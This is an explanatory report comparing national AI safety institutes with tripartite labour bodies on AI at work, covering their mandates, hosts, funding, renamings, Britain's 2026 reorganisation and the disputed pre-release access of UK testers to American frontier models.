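# National bodies for AI safety testing and for tripartite consultation on AI at work

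## Two kinds of public body: safety institutes and tripartite bodies on AI at work

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. The first opened in November 2023. A tripartite body is a standing body in which government, employers' organisations and trade unions have seats. Tripartite bodies are much older than safety institutes and follow the pattern of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which was founded in 1919 and is now the UN agency for labour standards. A few governments have recently set up or promised a tripartite body for AI at work.

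Staff at a safety institute test what an AI model can do, for instance whether it would help an amateur break into a computer network. Members of a tripartite body debate how employers use such models, who gains from them and who loses a job. Neither kind of body can usually order anyone to do anything. A government sets each body's tasks and powers in a mandate, and mandates differ a good deal from country to country.

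### How the safety institutes began

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce for the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It had £100 million in start-up funding, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and wanted it to have the same "agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By the autumn it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had a team able to test frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

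In early November 2023, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", according to a later progress report by the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became that institute on the closing day of the summit, to test new frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025.

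The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is still the clearest statement of the model. It gives the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The government wanted a public body mainly for two reasons. First, the companies that built the most advanced models did most of the testing themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, some tests, such as whether a model gives real help with a weapon, require secret knowledge that only the state holds.

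The paper also sets explicit limits on the institute. It is "not a regulator", so it cannot issue binding orders or impose penalties. It does not certify systems as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release them. The paper gave it no right of access to companies' systems. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce, and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute. This is voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may withdraw because no law requires it.

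In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, but employment was not among the institute's four evaluation priorities. These were misuse, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

The US announced its institute at the same summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, it was established at President Biden's direction within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A day later, NIST (2023) sought members for a consortium that would work on evaluation methods. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025. Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024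 within a public information technology agency to examine how to evaluate AI safety, according to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024).

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), grouped these three together. It found that all three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI systems and had no regulatory powers. It also reported criticisms that safety is too narrow a remit, that standards bodies already do some of the institutes' work, and that the institutes' closeness to industry might compromise their impartiality. The last problem seems the hardest to fix because, as Iyer (2024) pointed out in *From Safety to Innovation*, an institute needs good relations with AI companies to get access to their models.

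### Tripartite consultation and Convention 144

The ILO's *National Tripartite Social Dialogue* (2013), a guide for governments that want to set up national tripartite arrangements, defines tripartism as governments, employers and workers acting "as equal and independent partners to seek solutions to issues of common concern". Equality means that each side's views get equal consideration; the three need not have the same number of seats or the same responsibilities. Employers' organisations and unions, as the representatives of employers and workers, are called social partners.

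A tripartite body must include government as a party. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, seats employers, workers and a third group drawn from consumer, farming, environmental and other associations, but not government. The ILO calls this civil dialogue. An expert panel on AI that includes one trade unionist is not tripartite by the same test.

The best-known legal duty to hold tripartite consultations comes from the *Tripartite Consultation (International Labour Standards) Convention* (No. 144), which the ILO's conference adopted on 21 June 1976. A state that ratifies it "undertakes to operate procedures which ensure effective consultations" between representatives of government, employers and workers. Employers' and workers' organisations freely choose their representatives, and the two sides sit "on an equal footing" on any consultative body. Consultations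 take place at least once a year, and each country otherwise decides what form they take.

Article 5 of Convention 144 limits the duty to consult to the ILO's own business. Governments must consult on their replies to ILO questionnaires, their comments on draft texts, their proposals to their national authorities about newly adopted conventions, whether to reconsider conventions they have not ratified, questions arising from their reports to the ILO, and plans to leave a convention. The list does not include general labour policy or technology, so a government could comply fully without ever discussing workplace software.

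On 12 June 2026 the ILO's conference adopted Convention 193, on work that people get through digital platforms such as delivery apps. Among other subjects, it covers algorithmic management, in which software directs or assesses workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It applies to the self-employed as well as to employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Governments bound by Convention 144 must therefore consult the social partners on what they propose to do about this treaty, which deals partly with AI.

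Convention 150 of 1978 is broader. Its Article 5, reproduced in *Labour Administration and Social Dialogue* by the ILO's training centre, obliges states to arrange "consultation, cooperation and negotiation" with the social partners within their system of labour administration, which covers national labour policy generally. But the arrangements need only be "appropriate to national conditions", which gives a reluctant government wide discretion.

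A seat on a tripartite body also doesn't guarantee influence. The ILO has good reason to think well of national bodies for social dialogue, yet in the foreword to its own guide, Moussa Oumarou, then a director at the organisation, conceded that many were weak and marginal to policy, with vague mandates and little money.

### From information to veto

If a warehouse company wants to buy software that ranks its staff by speed, the staff can have any of five levels of say in the decision.

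On the lowest rung, information, managers tell workers or their union that the software is coming and what it records, but nobody has to discuss it. The other rungs depend on this one, because people cannot object to a ranking they do not know about.

Consultation means that managers ask for views and consider them before deciding. A union might object that the ranking punishes whoever handles the heavy goods. Managers must consider the objection but may still buy the software unchanged. The ILO says that consultation carries no decision-making power, and warns that without serious commitment it loses the support of those consulted. A duty to reply helps. In the Netherlands, according to the guide, the government is supposed to answer its Economic and Social Council within three months and explain itself if it does not follow the advice. The Dutch government's duty to ask the council for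 advice on all major social and economic questions ended in 1995, but the number of requests did not fall.

In negotiation, the union and the company try to reach a deal. The union might accept the software for planning shifts if the company promises not to use it for dismissals. An agreement commits both sides, but neither has to sign one. If talks fail, the company may well go ahead with the software and risk a dispute.

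Under co-determination, the law prevents the employer from acting without the agreement of workers' representatives. The best-known holders of such rights are German works councils, which the employees of a workplace elect. If the two sides deadlock over a software purchase, an arbitration panel can settle the terms, so the purchase can still go ahead. Where the representatives hold a veto instead, their refusal is final and the company must do without the software.

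The ILO's guide describes the lower three rungs as they apply to national policy. Co-determination and veto belong to workplace law. A tripartite body has no part in the warehouse's purchase, but it might advise a minister on whether employers should have to disclose their ranking software. Having a say at one level does not guarantee having one at the other. A union may have a seat on a national forum while its members in the warehouse lack even a right to information, and a works council may block a system in a country whose government never consults anyone about AI.

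### From research to licensing

For safety bodies the everyday case is a developer that plans to release a new model next month.

A body that only does research needs nothing from the developer. Its staff can design tests, study models already on the market and publish their findings, but they see a new model only when everyone else does. A body that tests by invitation gets earlier access for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its release. This access is voluntary, so the developer decides which version the staff see and how closely they can examine it. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, raised the concern that sending a model questions through an ordinary interface may not be enough for a thorough evaluation.

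When a body has the right to test, the law requires the developer to give it access. A body that can issue binding orders may also make the developer fix a fault or hold the model back, and punish refusal. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has both kinds of power. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions, which is why the IAPS researchers left it out of their first wave.

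Licensing, the top rung, keeps a model off the market until a public body approves it, as with a new medicine. On every lower rung, the developer can release the model unless somebody acts, so a slow or understaffed body lets it through. Developers fear licensing because the same slowness would block a release, and a government that wants it should fund enough examiners.

The ladders match only roughly. Higher on the workplace ladder, power passes to the people a decision affects, who may use it for their own interests, while on the safety ladder it passes to officials, who need a legal ground for what they do. The upper rungs also do not replace the lower ones. A regulator that cannot do the research will not know what to demand or how to interpret the answers, and a works council with a veto but no information about the software has no basis for deciding when to use the veto.

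### Where national designs differ

Two bodies at the same level can still differ greatly, and their legal basis is usually the first thing to check. A minister cannot alone abolish or redirect a statutory body, meaning one created by an act of parliament. Most of the bodies here lack that protection. In late 2024, *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, by the observatory Digital Watch, warned that an American institute based on a presidential order was exposed to the next president, and the institute was renamed within months. A label may also leave a body's legal basis unclear. *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum*, an entry in the Australian Government's official directory of public bodies, classes the forum as a "non-statutory advisory structure" but also cites a 2002 act on workplace relations.

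The choice of host matters because standards agencies, ministries and regulators have different working practices and budgets. The sharpest difference between the two kinds of body is in their membership. Safety institutes recruit people for their expertise, while tripartite bodies appoint people to represent governments, employers or workers. In Japan, however, many institute members serve part-time and keep their jobs in industry, as Digital Watch noted. The two kinds of body therefore also differ in their access to information. An institute may see an unreleased model under an agreement, but nothing in Convention 144 entitles a union delegate to see an employer's software or a developer's test results.

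Safety institutes produce test reports and free software tools, while tripartite bodies produce joint opinions, guidelines, codes of conduct and, at their most ambitious, national agreements. Companies and ministers can ignore the output of most of these bodies with no consequence beyond some embarrassment.

The table covers ten jurisdictions as of December 2026. The Dutch government's *Convention concerning tripartite consultations to promote the implementation of international labour standards* lists nearly 160 countries that have ratified Convention 144, including all nine countries in the table. Ratification therefore does not indicate that a country has a body for AI at work, and such bodies are rare. Australia has its forum, and Singapore's government, unions and employers declared in April 2026 that they intended to form a council, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *MOM, NTUC,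 SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council*. A dash means that no national body devoted to AI at work is documented, though general labour councils may still take up the subject.

The evidence for the safety column is uneven. Official notices document the British, American and Japanese launches. The evidence for Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the EU comes from Digital Watch's survey of late 2024, which found too little public information to judge the Canadian and Singaporean institutes' work. The Indian, French and Australian institutes are the newest. India was still consulting on its plans when Iyer wrote in October 2024, and earlier that year *AI Safety Institutes* listed France and Australia among the countries that had not yet announced a body.

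| Jurisdiction | Safety institute or equivalent | Tripartite body devoted to AI at work | Ratified Convention 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | AI Employment and Workplaces Forum | 1979 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | 2011 |
| European Union | AI Office, which is also a regulator | – | Only states ratify |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | – | 1982 |
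| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | – | 1978 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | – | 2002 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Tripartite Jobs Council (announced April 2026) | 2010 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | – | 1999 |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | – | 1977 |
| United States | US CAISI | – | 1988 |

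## Where governments place safety institutes, and what staff and money they get

Every government in the table put its national safety institute inside an existing organisation or spread it over several, rather than creating a free-standing agency. The host usually hires the staff and controls the money, and the institute inherits its way of working. A standards agency, for example, has experience getting rival companies to agree on a measurement, while a university has plenty of researchers but few with security clearance.

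### A ministry and a standards agency

The British government founded UK AISI with a policy paper, not an act of parliament, and made it a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no legal existence apart from its department, which signs its contracts and employs its people. This arrangement let ministers move fast. In its 2024 comparison *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the European think tank CFG counted 81 days from UK AISI's founding to its first progress report. By then, UK AISI had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. CFG also reported, only as anecdote, that some companies said they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first.

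In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported having over 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that the institute offers lower salaries than the private sector, but they also credit it with drawing top technical talent into government. Its total headcount, including policy and administrative staff, is undocumented, as are its pay bands and staff turnover. Turnover matters because a testing team loses much of its value if its best people leave for the companies whose models they test.

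In 2024, CFG reported a commitment, beyond the initial £100 million, to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, which the chancellor announced on 24 October, four days before the full Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Without a yearly split, the £120 million can't be converted into an annual budget.

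*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million for the Budget's new money. That sum includes funding for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's share is about a quarter. The chancellor's plans also included £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs, which the Treasury listed separately from the institute's money.

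The US government placed its AI safety institute in NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate. Companies were used to working with NIST's engineers, and the institute's consortium grew to more than 290 members, according to the technology blog hey.paris. A test method from NIST can become common practice without legislation. But hundreds of members take time to agree, while developers release new models every few months.

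Money was the bigger problem for the American institute, which had $10 million for 2024/25. Congress decides such sums year by year, and CFG warned that this exposed the institute to short-term politics, unlike the longer British commitment. Federal pay rules also cap NIST salaries far below what AI companies offer. The institute still hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, within 74 days of the start of its setup. US CAISI's current budget and headcount are undocumented.

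### An agency, a laboratory and a university

Japan's economy ministry placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that supports the country's software industry. Ministries and research bodies contribute people and knowledge, and a secretariat at the agency coordinates the work. This arrangement makes it easy to get many ministries and companies to support one set of guidelines. Independent testing is harder because the employers of the institute's part-time members from industry may have an interest in the result. In 2024 CFG listed the institute's funding as unclear.

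South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory that already had engineers and equipment. The drawback is that a laboratory plans projects over years, while a minister wants an answer within a week when a new model is in the news. South Korea is also the exception on legal basis, because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, specifically provides for a safety institute. But the act permits the science minister to run one without requiring it, so the institute has less legal protection than it appears to have.

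Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre opened in June 2022, before any government had a safety institute, with S$50 million (about US$37 million). According to the think tank CFG, it was unknown how much of that remained by 2024. CFG took the case as a sign that an existing organisation can start a new task quickly, because Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find weak points). A university also lets researchers publish freely and work with colleagues abroad, but it is poorly suited to tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as those for weapons.

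### Networks and hubs

France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 as a network without legal personality. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government office that analyses digital platforms. Inria and LNE had already launched a joint AI evaluation centre in July 2024, according to CFG.

A network without legal personality, such as France's INESIA, costs little and can start at once, but it cannot employ a tester, buy a computer or sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer. One of its members has to do these things. UK AISI has no legal personality either, but a single department can do them on its behalf. INESIA's members each keep their own budget and management, so if two of them want the same engineer for different work, INESIA has no authority as an employer to decide.

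India and Canada each combine a hub with partner institutions. India's technology minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the government's IndiaAI Mission. Universities and other partners are to carry out its projects. Its own budget is undocumented. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department. Much of the research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, an organisation that funds scientists across the country. The federal budget allotted C$50 million for 2024 to 2029, an average of C$10 million a year, and CFG called this funding modest but stable.

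A hub can draw on professors who would not leave their universities for a government job. But each partner that handles an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak, and a developer who grants access voluntarily may refuse for that reason.

China's nearest counterpart to a government safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no known budget or staff of its own. Its members do their own research and testing, and the association serves mainly as a Chinese contact for foreign institutes.

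A dash in the table below means the figure is undocumented. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they cannot be used to rank the institutes.

| Country | Host | Founding act | Documented money | Documented staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office (DSIT until 2026) | Policy paper, November 2023 | £100 million at the start; a further £120 million in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, October 2026 |
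| United States | NIST | Commerce Department announcement, November 2023 | $10 million for 2024/25 | – |
| Japan | IPA | Economy ministry launch, February 2024 | – | – |
| South Korea | ETRI | Government launch, November 2024; AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | – | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, 2022 | – |
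| France | Network of four public bodies | Government announcement, January 2025 | – | – |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, with partners | Ministerial announcement, January 2025 | – | – |
| Canada | Federal industry department, with partners | Government launch, November 2024 | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | – |
| China | Network of universities and laboratories | Launch, February 2025 | – | – |

The table has gaps because governments publicize an institute's launch and first grant but say much less about its running costs and staff numbers. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell a working laboratory from an institute that exists in name only.

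### Two renamings

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's register of public bodies gives the same date for the closure of its *AI Safety Institute* entry, and a change of name as the reason. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, to explain the decision.

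He wrote that the name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement in UK Parliament records described new partnerships with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

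Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", as Sims reported in *Security Matters*. The founding paper supports them on three of its four evaluation priorities. The exception was the fourth, harms to society, where the government now said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Work on manipulation continued, and in October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people. The renaming therefore changed the institute's work slightly, removing bias and adding crime.

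The defence partnership drew the sharpest criticism. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* called it a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and warned that such models have security flaws. The warning is reasonable, but it concerns armed forces using the models. A safety institute working with a defence laboratory might equally find those flaws before a soldier relies on the system.

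On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to hey.paris. The center's new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and securing American dominance of international AI standards.

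hey.paris concludes that the Trump administration gutted the institute, which is too strong. Lutnick kept the evaluation of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October 2026 British ministers were still describing joint work with the US government ahead of new evaluations, according to Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The testing survived, but the purpose around it changed. An institute founded to measure the risks of AI now also had to defend American companies against foreign rules, and that gives other governments a reason to read its findings on foreign models with some care.

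Neither minister needed a vote in the legislature. hey.paris argues that the American institute fell because it existed "at executive discretion" and that a safety institute needs a basis in law. An act would have forced Lutnick to go to Congress before he rewrote the mission, but it would not have secured the money, which Congress sets anyway, or the choice of director. A statute also slows changes that most people would welcome. In October 2026 British ministers needed only a press release to set UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision).

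### Britain's reorganisation of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished DSIT, the three-year-old department that hosted the institute. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the break-up on 21 July, when officials had evidently not yet decided where the government's own digital service would go.

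Official pages differ on which part of government is responsible for UK AISI. According to Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, responsibility would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave the destination as the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute's website still named DSIT in October, as did the footer under a letter its directors published there on 30 November.

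The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, according to the government's official page for the institute in November 2026. The new prime ministerial office combines Number 10 with core Cabinet Office functions, so the two July announcements describe much the same move at different levels of detail. The institute's own website is out of date, since it names a department that no longer exists.

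The same office houses a new AI Taskforce, whose job is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread AI through the public sector and promote growth. Like the 2023 taskforce, it is modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce itself reports to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet. In August the government appointed Ollie Ilott to lead it as director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott previously directed the safety institute.

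Jade Leung had been both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. At the end of September she left both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

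That letter to Burnham described the growing risks of AI. On 30 November, the day it was published, he told a committee of senior members of parliament that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, a view he said came from talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. He also promised that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

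Whether the new structure works better than the old one is disputed. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) called AI policy the most fragmented part of the reorganisation. The business department took emerging technologies and AI adoption in the economy, the culture department took the government's AI incubator, and the centre of government took the safety institute and the taskforce. Ball doubted that the minister nominally in charge would oversee much of this day to day. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

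Ball wrote only a week after the change, and some of the later news is better. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, so the move had not stopped its testing. DSIT had its own problems, including low morale and "perpetual restructuring", according to Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government. The new Cabinet committee might bring the separated parts back together, but at the start of December it was too new to judge.

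### Near to ministers or independent of them

The case for placing an institute at the centre of government rests largely on speed and authority. A warning passed up through a department can be weakened on the way, whereas directors of an institute at the centre could write directly to the prime minister. The prime minister can also telephone the head of an AI company, as Burnham did with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the days before his announcement. Such calls are very useful to an institute with no legal power to demand a model. Ball cites as a precedent the Government Digital Service, which in its early years modernised public services online because it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could push reluctant departments.

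One argument against this arrangement is that UK AISI, which tests whether AI is dangerous, shares an office with the AI Taskforce, which exists to spread AI and promote growth. If UK AISI found a serious fault in a model that the taskforce wanted to use across the public sector, both groups would bring the problem to the same ministers. The government is also accepting support from two companies whose models its staff evaluate. The October package founded an AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from UK AISI, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to the Treasury.

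The institute published its November letter because the prime minister asked it to. A prime minister could also ask it not to publish something, and no outsider would know. This matters most abroad, because Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. A foreign government may reasonably wonder whether a body so close to him would publish a result that reflected badly on British policy.

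Distance from ministers does not guarantee independence, though. NIST is a technical agency with a long reputation for neutrality, yet Lutnick changed its institute's mission with one announcement. Researchers at a university or laboratory are freer to publish, but they may get less information from the security services and wait longer for a minister's attention.

The British institute has so far mainly advised its own government, and the Cabinet Office is probably the best place for that work. If the institute is also to produce test results that foreigners and the public can trust, it needs some protection from the Cabinet Office. Parliament could provide this without moving the institute again, for instance by giving its directors a fixed term and requiring it to publish results on a set timetable, with exceptions for dangerous details.

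## How institutes test models they have no right to demand

UK AISI's directors can write to the prime minister, but neither UK AISI nor US CAISI can require a company to provide a model. Before a release, each institute sees only what the developer agrees to show it. In September 2026, UK AISI learned that even a developer's consent may not be enough to get access.

### From the agreement to the published result

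Access usually starts with a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what both sides intend that normally creates no legal duty. OpenAI and Anthropic began their partnerships with the American institute, now US CAISI, in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that the two older partnerships now rested on "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These changes were made without a vote in Congress. Leading developers also voluntarily let UK AISI test their models.

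The developer then decides what to hand over. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished. Testers of its o3 model, who included the British and American institutes, received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, according to the company's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Testers need both. An early checkpoint gives them more time, but the developer keeps training the model, so their results may no longer hold on release day. Testing the final candidate avoids this problem, but it arrives late.

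Testers also need to know whether a model's safeguards are on, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. An institute with access only to Fable can study how well the refusals hold, but it learns much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

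Developers of closed models normally keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. Testers who had the weights could run the model on their own computers, alter it and examine its inner workings. Instead, they send questions to the developer's machines and read the answers, which is awkward when the questions draw on state secrets. Companies have a fair reason not to share the weights, because every copy is another target for thieves. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told *The Guardian* that even the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing the models. Anybody can download the weights of an open model, so an institute needs no agreement to test one, but it has to wait for the release.

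No law gives UK AISI a set number of days for its tests. In the US, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet, according to the news article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that officials met technology leaders in August to settle the details, that the review was to cover only closed models, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the process.

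In return for access, testers keep some information secret because it would help malicious users or, as with details of computing power and training, competitors. A tester's public conclusions may therefore rest on evidence that readers never see. The American nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, faced this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR had read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on such material.

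The developer is often the first to report the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside testers' findings in its own system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, "where possible and relevant". In the summary of its September card, Anthropic covered METR's tests in one sentence, which said the findings were consistent with its own assessment. A developer with the right to cut secrets from a tester's report has to see the draft, so it can dispute the conclusions before anyone else reads them.

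### The request from Washington

The White House began taking control of who sees new American models in the early summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company withdrew access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that officials were concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Access later returned. Two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" but that OpenAI would work with the government, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

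By July the government was also approving which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

At the start of September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. It wrote that it was working with the US government to reach more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Jones, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed UK AISI. The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic".

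The explanation came on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

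The official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of Astra fits that account only if American agencies had already finished with it, or if the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, UK AISI could use it like any other customer, so it lost only early access. The withholding of Mythos 5.1 did more damage because that model was not on general sale. The institute could use Fable 5.1, the same model, but only with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas that matter most to it.

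On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, UK AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after quiet lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

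The British government gave Parliament its own account the next day. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, wrote that ministers had spent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

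Narayan did not mention the White House's request, and a reader unaware of it would take "retain" to mean that access had never stopped. The only model he named is Google's, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. His statement therefore shows that UK AISI was testing new models by 12 October, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, exactly the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. It may have been longer, because the institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since about 1 September, nearly six weeks before the reported reversal.

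### Why developers cooperate, and when they stop

A developer that lets UK AISI test its models gets free help from specialists, some of whom have knowledge about weapons that companies are not allowed to have. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company is much better off learning of a fault privately from a government tester than from a criminal after launch. But the help is worth less when others offer it too, and they see growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A company in a hurry may decide that a British test would only repeat an American one.

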